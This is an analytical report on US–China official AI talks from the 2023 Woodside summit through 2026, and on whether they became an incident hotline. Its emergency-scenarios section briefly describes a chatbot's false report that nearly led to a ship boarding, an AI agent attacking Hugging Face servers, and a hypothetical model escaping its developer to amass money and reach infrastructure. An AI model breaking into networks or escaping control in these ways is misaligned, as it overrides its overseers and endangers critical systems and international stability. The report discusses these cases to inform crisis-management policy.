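# US–China government talks on AI since the 2023 Woodside summit, and whether they became a crisis channel

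## What was agreed, and how a dialogue differs from a crisis line

Since November 2023, the governments of the United States and China have twice agreed to hold official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first agreement at Woodside, California, which led to a single meeting of officials, in Geneva in May 2024. Six months after that meeting, the two presidents jointly stated that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The effort then stopped, but it resumed under Donald Trump, who agreed with Xi in September 2026 to hold a new AI dialogue and set up a channel for incidents involving AI. The news site ChinaTechNews, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called that channel "nuclear-hotline-style". A nuclear hotline is a high standard to meet, and by mid-November 2026 neither government had published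 the channel's staffing or rules.

The main events, in order:

- November 2023: Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside during the week of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, agree to open government talks on AI.
- May 2024: US and Chinese officials hold their one meeting under that agreement, in Geneva.
- November 2024: On the 16th, Biden and Xi state that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
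- May 2026: Trump, visiting Beijing, agrees with Xi to start a new government dialogue on AI.
- September 2026: During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agree on a further round of AI talks and on a channel for AI incidents.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen on the 19th and discuss human control of AI; the next round of the dialogue is due this month.

The Geneva meeting was supposed to start a series. A few weeks later, Ruhl (2024) described it in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* as the first of the meetings that Biden and Xi had promised. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the gap of more than two years after Geneva was remarkable, given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents.

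It is harder to say exactly when the gap ended. In September 2026 both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies that they already counted one. This was probably the discussion their economic teams held in New York on 20 September, days before the summit, which China Daily called "dialogues" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In a photo caption in a 24 November opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Caixin still described the round due in November as upcoming.

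Much of what the public knows about these meetings comes from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes. The other side does not have to approve a readout, so two readouts of the same meeting can differ, often in informative ways. For the September summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the text from China's State Council contain almost the same sentences about the dialogue and the channel. The US version uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. It also puts the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version has "in" rather than "by".

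The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ much more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, which Xiong (2026) took from the state news agency Xinhua for *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for better communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account includes no agreement about military decisions. It is safer to treat a point as agreed only when both governments have published it, and as one government's claim when only one has. By that standard, the two sides agreed in September to set up an incident channel, but neither account of the Shenzhen meeting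 mentions it.

### Dialogues, hotlines and warnings

An intergovernmental dialogue, which diplomats also call Track 1, is a set of scheduled talks between officials who speak for their governments, as in Geneva. The participants in a Track 2 dialogue are scholars, former officials or company staff who do not speak for their governments. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between AI scientists. Ruhl quotes the participants' 2024 Beijing statement, in which they warned that unsafe AI systems could pose catastrophic or even existential risks. Scientists can sign such a warning fairly easily, partly because it commits neither government to anything.

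In both kinds of dialogue, the two sides agree on a date and an agenda, and their delegations meet, present their views and go home to report. Delaying a meeting by a month does little harm. A good dialogue can leave the two governments with a shared vocabulary and a few officials who know each other, and it can produce the text of an agreement, but it can't carry a warning when no meeting is planned.

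A crisis line, or hotline, is a standing means of contact for use during an emergency, with named people at both ends. It has no set agenda. It must work at any hour, including on public holidays, and the person who answers must understand the message and quickly get it to somebody with the authority to act, for instance by ordering a ship to turn round or a company to shut down a server.

The first hotline between Washington and Moscow shows why the distinction matters. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments were in contact, but their messages travelled slowly. According to Ruhl, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages by a telegraph runner, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled that the embassy could only pray he would go straight to the Western Union office without stopping to chat with a girl. The two governments signed the hotline agreement the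 next year. Leaders later used the line during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, among other crises.

A crisis line does not come with a rule for when to use it. Under incident notification, one government warns another about a particular event, following a rule that both accepted beforehand. Washington and Moscow added such a rule in the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, eight years after setting up their hotline. The agreement covered warnings over the hotline about accidents with nuclear weapons, as well as notice of planned missile launches.

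The US–China plan of 2026 blurs the distinction between a dialogue and a crisis line. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that after the New York talks in September, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. In a November speech, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), Bessent described a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Both statements describe a warning system. A warning can be a single message in one direction, but a crisis usually requires more, because the government that receives the warning will want answers to its questions before it decides what to do.

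It is also unclear how much the two sides had settled when they announced the channel. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the notification system as something Washington intended to propose. The presidents probably agreed to create a channel and left its workings for later.

### What an AI emergency would look like

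"AI incident" is a loose term that could cover anything from a chatbot's bad advice to a runaway weapon. For a line between two governments, the relevant emergencies are those that could get worse if the governments don't talk. Three kinds come up most often.

One is a military system whose behaviour looks like an attack. Ruhl imagines an autonomous system, one of thousands the United States plans to deploy, malfunctioning in the South China Sea or losing contact with the rest of its swarm. Chinese forces see it doing something threatening, and the US military wants to tell them that nobody intended it.

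No case quite like that is on the public record, but a similar one has been reported. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 intelligence analysts at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding operation was under way when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was wrong. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to respond, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter, so the details deserve some caution. If the account is right, a person inside the US system prevented the boarding. Had the analyst been slower, Beijing would have seen American troops seize a Chinese ship and could not have known that a software error was the cause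 unless Washington said so.

The next kind is a model that breaks into another country's network without anyone's permission. Huxiu mentions an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Suppose an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese power company. The defenders would see an intrusion from the United States, and since states hack each other all the time, they would probably assume that a state had ordered it. It would help if the United States told China that the agent was American and that nobody had sent it, and explained how to shut it out. But this would be embarrassing to admit, and China might not believe it.

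A crisis line could also be needed when a model escapes its developer's control. In Ruhl's example, China learns that an advanced system from a leading laboratory in a third country has begun to accumulate money on the world's stock markets and is trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Neither Washington nor Beijing has acted against the other, but they need the line to work together, and Ruhl thinks they might have only minutes.

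A stray drone is a matter for military officers, an intrusion for cyber defenders, and a runaway model for people who can reach the laboratories and the companies that own the data centres, so the same office would not naturally handle all three.

### Four questions for a crisis channel

Neither government has published a test for when talks amount to a crisis channel. This report applies the four questions below, which are based on how hotlines work, to each step since Woodside. No treaty or official text sets these questions as a standard.

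1. Who answers?
2. What must each side report?
3. How fast?
4. What happens after a message arrives?

Each end of the channel needs a point of contact, meaning the office or person named to send and receive messages, and someone on duty at all times. Whoever answers also needs enough rank and authority to act on a message. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials discussed early warnings in New York, with Bessent leading for the United States. A treasury department can reasonably negotiate an agreement, but it has no authority to recall military drones. Messages about military accidents might go through another route. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.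 Nobody has explained publicly how the two arrangements would fit together. As late as 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not identify who would staff the AI channel.

What each side must report depends on a notification threshold, the agreed level of seriousness at which one government should warn the other. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British research organisation, of 306 cases in July 2026 in which an AI system escaped control in some way, or about ten a day. Hardly any of these can have warranted alerting a minister, and officials would soon stop paying attention to a channel that carried them all. Bessent's description, "serious" incidents and those that could affect national security, is narrower but leaves open who decides whether a case qualifies. Huxiu reports that the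 two sides disagreed on this because China did not want the United States alone to control the definition.

A single notification deadline for every kind of incident would probably be a mistake. If Ruhl is right that a runaway model might leave only minutes to respond, a one-day deadline would be useless in that case, but it might be enough for a flaw that a company finds in its own model before anyone has exploited it.

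The steps after a warning is sent are the easiest to neglect, because sending it can seem sufficient. The recipient has to confirm that the message arrived, ask questions and get technical detail that is good enough to act on. Both sides also need some idea of what they will refrain from doing in the meantime. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has a similar list of things for the two governments to settle, which leaves out who answers the phone but includes which incidents to report, how soon to report them, what information to share and what to do when one side fails to report.

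Ruhl points out that even a well-designed crisis line helps only if both governments use it, and that China has left existing lines unanswered in past crises.

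## The Woodside agreement of November 2023

The White House's account of the Woodside summit has one sentence on the agreement to hold AI talks, and China's has less than a sentence. Biden and Xi met for more than four hours on 15 November 2023, at a country estate south of San Francisco. They also had to discuss fentanyl, Taiwan, trade restrictions, and their armed forces, which had largely stopped talking to each other. AI was new to the agenda, which their officials had spent months preparing.

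### From Bali to Woodside

The two presidents had last met in Bali in November 2022, three months after China suspended several military contacts in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Gupta (2024), in *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties*, describes the aim at Bali as building "guardrails", meaning regular contact and mutual assurances that would stop competition from turning into conflict.

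Little of this happened for months, partly because in February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it accused of spying. According to Gupta, Xi would not take a call from Biden immediately afterward. Nine months later, in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing the President's Upcoming Bilateral* (2023), a US official told reporters that the episode had shown how hard it was to reach anyone senior in Beijing when it mattered.

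Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, did much to repair relations, meeting in Vienna in May, Malta in September and Washington in October. By early November, officials from the two countries were holding regular consultations on finance and maritime affairs and had even met to discuss nuclear arms control. Gupta's detailed list of these meetings includes none about AI.

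Both governments had meanwhile taken positions on AI elsewhere. In October Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which set out how Beijing thought the world should manage the technology. At the end of the month Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to notify the government when training AI models that pose security risks and to share the results of safety tests. A few days later, both countries attended an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which Science|Business' *Xi-Biden summit resumes research and technology collaboration on climate* (2023) describes as a promise of joint government action against the danger of advanced AI running out of control.

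That signature probably made agreement at Woodside easier. Two weeks before the summit, China had already signed a document, along with many others, accepting that advanced AI carried risks that governments should address together. Agreeing to a similar sentence in a bilateral text required very little more from Beijing.

It was less clear which Chinese agency the Americans would be talking to. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan 2023), which the Carnegie Endowment published the day after the summit, noted that two agencies had a claim to lead. The Cyberspace Administration, which writes most of China's AI rules, was the main author of the October initiative, but the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Bletchley. China's leaders had sent mixed messages about which agency would handle AI abroad.

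### The nuclear pledge that did not come

On the Saturday before the summit, the South China Morning Post raised expectations much higher. In *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, Patrick, Magnier and Wang cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents would pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads.

Several people who followed US–China relations closely doubted that the summit would produce a pledge on AI. Bishop (2023) said in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations; Xi speeches to PLA*, a newsletter on Chinese politics, that he would be "shocked" by one, though he had heard that the two sides might set up a working group. Matt Murray, the State Department's official for the APEC meetings, said he did not expect an "agreement" on AI. When a reporter asked on the White House's preview call whether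 AI would come up, an official said only that it was possible.

The best forecast was Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks on* (2023), published the day before the summit. Its sources expected a formal channel, either Track 1 or "Track 1.5", in which officials meet with people from outside government. "Channel" here meant a series of meetings, and nobody Semafor quoted described an emergency line.

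The summit produced no pledge on AI and nuclear weapons. Biden said at his press conference afterwards that experts from the two countries would discuss AI's risks, but neither he nor either government's readout mentioned nuclear weapons in that connection. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) contains a good clue to why. Earlier that year, the United States had published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI for other countries to endorse. The first version included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Two days before Woodside, the State Department's Bonnie Jenkins explained that Washington had removed the promise because it might have stopped some states from signing. If the promise was too much for some of the countries Washington was courting, China was unlikely to accept it at a single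 summit, especially as China had not endorsed the declaration even after the promise was removed.

The newspaper's sources may, however, have known of a real proposal and thought it was much closer to agreement than it was. Biden and Xi did issue a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, and Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that it took more than a year to negotiate. If so, American officials must have been raising the subject with China by about the time of Woodside.

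### Two accounts of one agreement

The American text is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), and the Chinese one is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). The two match closely on climate and military contacts, sometimes word for word, which suggests that officials had agreed on the wording beforehand. They share little on AI beyond the phrase "government talks".

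| | White House | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaders did | "affirmed the need" for action through "U.S.-China government talks" | "agreed to promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation", including "China-U.S. government talks on AI" |
| Purpose of the talks | to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" | none given; elsewhere in the text, AI is an area for "mutually beneficial cooperation" |
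| Place in the text | a paragraph of its own, after the military contacts | in one sentence with a working group on illegal drugs |
| Level of officials, date, agenda, use in a crisis | nothing | nothing |

In the Carnegie assessment, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and the Chinese statement "more vague" than the American one. The comparison is fair regarding the purpose of the talks, since the Chinese text does not indicate that they had anything to do with danger. But the Chinese text is firmer about the commitment. In it, the presidents "agreed" to something, while in the American text they only "affirmed the need" for it. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, is blunter still. It is two sentences long and gives no reason for the talks.

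Biden's public remarks don't settle the matter. Before the meeting, he named AI, climate change and counternarcotics as challenges that "demand our joint efforts" (White House, *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2023), which is close to how the Chinese later put it. Xi did not mention AI in his opening remarks. Afterwards, Biden spoke of getting "our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023). The two presidents could easily have left Woodside with different ideas of what they had set up.

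This difference mattered because of US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Four weeks before the summit, the US government had tightened those controls and added several Chinese AI chipmakers to a trade blacklist. According to the Chinese account, Xi told Biden at Woodside that such measures "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". According to the American readout, Biden replied that the United States would continue to prevent its advanced technology from being used against its security.

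The texts left open whether the talks could cover chips. The White House wrote that the talks were about safety, which would put chips outside their scope. But if they were about cooperation on AI in general, a Chinese delegation could reasonably ask why the United States was withholding chips. Semafor had already reported Bishop's prediction that Beijing would use a working group "to complain about tech controls".

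### Why the soldiers were elsewhere

The summit's main result for crisis management was the return of military contacts. The two governments agreed to resume the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a yearly meeting of defence officials, and high-level communication between their armed forces. They also restored the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, at which officers from both sides discuss safety at sea and in the air. Commanders responsible for the same region would again speak by telephone.

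The Chinese version adds that all this would happen "on the basis of equality and respect". The Americans worried that China would cut the contacts off again the next time it was angry. A US official told the Associated Press (2023) that Biden had been "very clear" to Xi that such contacts should be institutionalised and were not a gift or favour to either side.

Isaac Kardon, writing in the same Carnegie assessment as Sheehan, pointed out that none of these links was new and thought none would do much about the growing military tension. Even on the military side, the governments restored the general meetings by name, but neither text mentioned the Crisis Communications Working Group, which would have been useful. The two defence establishments had set it up in 2020 to develop ways of preventing and managing crises, and Gupta found its fate after Woodside "unclear".

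Neither government explained why AI was left off the agenda of these military meetings, but there are several likely reasons. One is that the Americans had tried to discuss military AI before. Sheehan told Semafor that, from what he had heard, US diplomats had approached China about such talks at different times and had "gotten burned", because they felt the Chinese side was not taking part seriously.

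Military contacts were also fragile. Kardon describes a long pattern of Beijing withholding them to show displeasure and later offering to resume them as a concession. Any AI dialogue held within them would have stopped whenever they did. The White House named the risks of "advanced AI systems", which private companies build and civilian agencies regulate, at least for now. Both countries had just shown at Bletchley that they could agree to a declaration on those risks.

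Putting the AI talks on a separate track had a drawback, though. The agreement did not connect them to the armed forces, which would have to handle an incident such as a stray drone. Several commentators wrote as if it had. Gupta says the talks aimed to make rules to keep unsupervised AI away from the command of critical weapons, especially nuclear ones, and Asia Times reported that the presidents had affirmed the need for talks on AI in "sensitive military functions". Neither readout contains either statement. Both writers were probably relying on what the press had expected the week before. The agreement did not forbid the delegations to discuss weapons, but it gave neither side a right to insist on it.

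### Six months of preparation

The first official step after the summit came ten weeks later, when Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok for more than 12 hours on 26 and 27 January 2024. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) presents the meeting as a follow-up to Woodside. The Diplomat (2024) reported that China's foreign ministry described it as carrying out what the presidents had agreed.

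According to Hong Kong Free Press' *China, US say top officials had candid, substantive talks in Bangkok* (2024), the two men agreed in Bangkok to set up the intergovernmental dialogue on AI "in the spring". John Kirby, a White House spokesman, told reporters two days later that they had also reviewed "artificial intelligence safety and risks", according to PTI's *US and Chinese officials hold over 12-hour meet in Bangkok* (2024). Kirby said military communication had already resumed. The two countries' top uniformed officers had spoken by video on 21 December, about five weeks after the Woodside summit.

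In March 2024, China joined more than 120 other countries in co-sponsoring a US-led resolution on AI in the United Nations General Assembly. The South China Morning Post (2024) took this as one of several signs that the two governments were willing to cooperate on regulating AI. The resolution was non-binding, however, and China still stayed out of the US initiative on responsible military use of AI.

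Biden and Xi spoke by telephone on 2 April 2024. According to the White House's summary of the call, they reviewed progress on the Woodside commitments, including talks on AI risks. Secretary of State Antony Blinken then travelled to Beijing and announced on 26 April, at the end of his visit, that the first AI talks would take place in the coming weeks. The talks opened in Geneva on 14 May, almost six months after the summit.

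The pace was not especially slow for diplomacy between rivals. But senior officials had now discussed AI in Bangkok, on the presidents' call and in Beijing, and the only public result was a date for the Geneva meeting. Biden administration officials who previewed that meeting for reporters described it as an opening exchange of views, according to the Macau Daily Times.

### Did the leaders want a red phone?

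The Woodside mandate allowed officials to meet and talk about AI, and the American text adds that they should discuss risk and safety. The mandate did not create a working group on AI, although China announced one on drugs in the same sentence as the AI talks. The White House readout ends with a list of ten areas for continued consultation between officials, from maritime affairs to agriculture and disability, and AI is not among them. Officials received no instructions to negotiate a text, name a point of contact or agree on which incidents to report to each other.

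*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk (2026)*, a Los Angeles Times article from the week of Trump's visit to Beijing, gives the leaders a bolder aim than earlier accounts do. It says Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced at Woodside that the two capitals needed a channel, "a red phone for AI in case of emergencies". If that were right, the failure to build one before 2026 would mean that officials had not carried out an order from the top.

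The texts of 2023 don't support the article's "red phone" account. The phrase is the reporter's, and the only named source on what the Chinese leaders thought is Sullivan, whose quoted words are much more modest. He says that "at a conceptual level" Xi and Wang "had a conviction on that and authorized it". Going by the sentence before, "that" is the need for some form of cooperation on a grave technology. He adds that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and saw "a longer-term process that would play out over time", which is not how people who want an emergency line usually think of it. Sullivan's essay, published four months earlier, discusses Geneva and the nuclear statement at some length but doesn't mention an emergency line.

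The leaders may have discussed an AI crisis channel in private and published nothing, but the Americans had no obvious reason to hide it. On the preview call, an official had listed setting up "crisis communication mechanisms" among the purposes of diplomacy with China. Biden was also eager to tell reporters that he and Xi had agreed to take each other's calls if either had a concern about "anything between our nations". He said Xi had raised the idea.

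That promise is the closest thing to a hotline that came out of Woodside, and in principle it would cover an AI emergency. Gupta thought it might lead to a broader, civilian-run system for managing crises. But it rests on Biden's word, since neither readout includes it, and it depends on both presidents being awake, available and already briefed on what has gone wrong. It would work poorly if a runaway model left only minutes to respond. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a link for AI incidents, which the White House called a "communication channel", as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

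## The Geneva meeting of May 2024

US and Chinese officials held the only meeting under the Woodside agreement in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They met behind closed doors and published no transcript, so the evidence is thin. American officials briefed reporters four days beforehand, and each government issued a short readout the day after. A few of the people involved have since given much gloomier accounts than those in the readouts.

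### The two delegations

After Woodside, it was unclear whether the Cyberspace Administration or the Ministry of Science and Technology would speak for China on AI. Beijing sent officials from both to Geneva, led by a diplomat. The list below combines the White House readout with the Chinese one, which the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced in full.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Tarun Chhabra, the senior director responsible for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's security staff; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
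| Agencies | White House (NSC); Department of State; Department of Commerce | Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission (the state planner); Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

Yang's job was to manage relations with the United States, including but not limited to AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles international negotiations on AI governance, did not lead the delegation. An analysis in Geopolitechs concluded from this that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as US–China diplomacy and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety, while the Americans saw it as a professional exchange about safety. That is a reasonable reading of the choice of chair, because an official responsible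 for the whole relationship will naturally raise whatever his government most dislikes about American policy. In May 2024, export controls were among Beijing's main objections.

Later writers have drawn a sharper contrast between the two delegations. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the meeting a "mismatch" for the same reason.

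The agency lists suggest this is slightly too simple. China's delegation included the agency that writes most of its AI rules and two ministries that deal with technology. The American chairs held policy jobs, as did another participant, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, also attended. Neither government's readout named anyone below the chairs, so outsiders can't count the engineers on each side. China probably had people in the room who could have discussed the technology, although their chair had come mainly for another purpose.

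The defence ministries were almost certainly absent. Before the meeting, US officials would not say whether the Pentagon or its Chinese counterpart would take part, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024). Afterwards, neither government listed either ministry among the participants. The White House introduced its list of Chinese agencies with the word "including", so that list may be incomplete, but both governments are unlikely to have left out a defence ministry that attended. A month later, China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) mentioned defence departments as possible participants in future rounds.

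This makes it hard to accept another claim by MacCarthy and Schonander, that the meeting focused on military applications of AI. Neither readout mentions them. Military AI may well have come up, since Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported beforehand that the delegates would discuss it. But no one has shown that any delegate could speak for either country's armed forces.

### What each side wanted from the meeting

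On the Friday before the meeting, senior US officials told reporters that the talks would cover risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced AI systems. Each side would describe how it dealt with those risks at home and what role it saw for international governance. The Americans would also explain their principles of AI safety. The officials were anonymous and seemed anxious to lower expectations, and they were more precise about what the talks would leave out:

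- They wanted no joint statement and no other "deliverables".
- The United States would not discuss technical collaboration with China or joint research on the most advanced AI.
- US "technology protection policies", which include the export controls, were "not up for negotiation".
- Election interference was not specifically on the agenda, though it had come up in earlier meetings.

*US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt) reported that the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match an American declaration that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Asked whether this would be a priority in Geneva, an official expected a discussion of "the full range of risks" but declined to elaborate. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considered human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear"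 for an agreement on military AI (Keaten 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

US officials gave reasons for attending other than reaching an agreement. One told reporters that the results would shape later rounds, and compared the talks to Cold War diplomacy with the Soviet Union, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Another told the South China Morning Post that the United States would have more credibility with the rest of the world on AI if other countries saw it "engaging seriously" with Beijing on safety. The Americans also planned to complain in person that they believed China was deploying AI in civilian, military and security work in ways that harmed the security of the United States and its allies.

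The officials also said it was "worth opening a channel for communication", which in context meant further conversations of the same kind. They spoke of reducing "the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict", the purpose of a crisis line, but they did not propose one, and none of their listed topics dealt with emergencies.

China published much less in advance. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed three topics: the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern". The last was broad enough for the Chinese delegation to raise almost anything. According to China-US Focus, the delegation tried to reverse the tightening of US technology controls and suggested joint AI research and development projects. The Americans had publicly ruled out both only days before.

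These requests were consistent with the Chinese account of Woodside, in which AI was an area for cooperation. Meanwhile, Martina and Hunnicutt reported that the Biden administration planned to put guardrails around the American models behind popular chatbots, to keep the technology from China and Russia. Existing controls mostly covered chips and the machines that make them. The Chinese delegates were therefore going to hear about the dangers of advanced AI from a government that was considering new ways to keep it from them, and they very likely connected the warnings with the restrictions.

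Julian Gewirtz, a former NSC senior director for China, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Chinese at first gave the American proposal for AI talks "the cold shoulder". By his account, they later agreed to talk because they decided that the world expected the two leading AI powers to show some leadership and that they had little to lose. If that is right, China could get most of what it wanted just by attending.

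### Comparing the readouts

The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department posted its readout on WeChat. The White House issued its own as a statement from NSC spokesperson Adrienne Watson. The quotations in the right-hand column below come from Geopolitechs' translation.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professionally, and constructively" |
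| Subject | approaches to "AI safety and risk management" | risks of AI, global governance and other issues |
| Benefits of AI | sustainable development, for rich and poor countries alike, provided that AI is "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | economic and social development, with AI that is "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| International rules | "global consensus" on safe AI; no forum named | a widely accepted framework, with the United Nations "playing a leading role" |
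| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| What comes next | the United States "affirmed the need to maintain open lines of communication" | both sides will keep implementing the presidents' consensus from San Francisco |

The White House reported that the Americans had accused China of misusing AI, and the Chinese government reported that it had complained about export controls. Neither government mentioned the other's complaint.

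The two governments' accounts overlap very little. Both governments wrote that they had exchanged views on the risks of AI and how to manage them, and both called the exchange constructive. Only China wrote that the two sides "recognized" that AI brings both opportunities and risks, which sounds like a shared conclusion but would be hard for anyone to dispute. The sentence about open lines of communication appears only in the American text, as something the United States affirmed, with no sign that China joined in.

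Translation has made the Chinese text look slightly friendlier than it is. The third topic in the original is 各自关切的其他问题, which means other issues that concern each side, but Geopolitechs and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) both translated this as issues of "mutual concern". The difference is small but relevant, because each delegation seems to have brought its own list. Translations of China's complaint also vary. Geopolitechs has a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure", while CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on the Chinese government's site, has a "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression".

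The American complaint is vaguer. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, pointed out that Watson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant or who besides China was guilty of it. Geopolitechs guessed that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, while the Institute for China-America Studies, a research organisation in Washington, took it to mean military uses. The briefing before the meeting supports both readings, since the officials had objected to China's civilian, military and security uses of AI. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a CNAS essay by Remler and Jacob Stokes, remarks that Beijing's use of AI against dissidents complicates discussions of misuse, so surveillance was probably part of the complaint.

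Neither readout contains an agreed text, and the Americans had never sought one. The two governments also did not name anyone to stay in contact between meetings or set a date for a second round, though neither step would have required a treaty. The Geopolitechs analysis nevertheless inferred from the friendly adjectives that a second meeting was likely, but none followed under Biden.

### What participants said later

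The harshest account appeared two years later, in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation had arrived with high hopes, which were "abruptly dashed". They said the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

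Four attendees is a good number of sources for a closed meeting, but the article does not identify them or their delegations. They were probably mostly American, because the story is about American hopes. It appeared in the week of Trump's trip to Beijing, when people who had worked on the first attempt had some reason to explain why it had achieved so little. The "high hopes" are a bit surprising, because officials had told reporters to expect only an exchange of views. But governments do lower expectations in public while keeping higher ones in private. The American delegation may have hoped for a serious conversation about losing control of advanced AI, even if it expected no agreement.

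The part about export controls is well supported. China's readout confirms that its delegation protested against US restrictions, and China-US Focus described the same effort a month after the meeting, well before anyone had reason to see the meeting as a failure. Singer adds that a "chips for safety" deal, under which Washington would ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024, but does not say who proposed it or whether it came up in Geneva. Nobody has said publicly how much of the day was spent on chips.

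There is less evidence that the Chinese found runaway AI "academic", but the evidence available supports the claim. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese regarded much of the American talk of misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and loss of control as "a bit abstract". In Sullivan's view, they thought it had little to do with how China was using AI. The Geopolitechs analysis is better evidence in one respect, because its author wrote it soon after the meeting and was sympathetic to the dialogue. The author, a former international law practitioner who had joined several expert discussions on AI governance, thought "concrete research" might still be needed to prove that AI posed existential risks. A Chinese official who held that view could easily have sounded dismissive to an American who had come to Geneva to discuss such risks.

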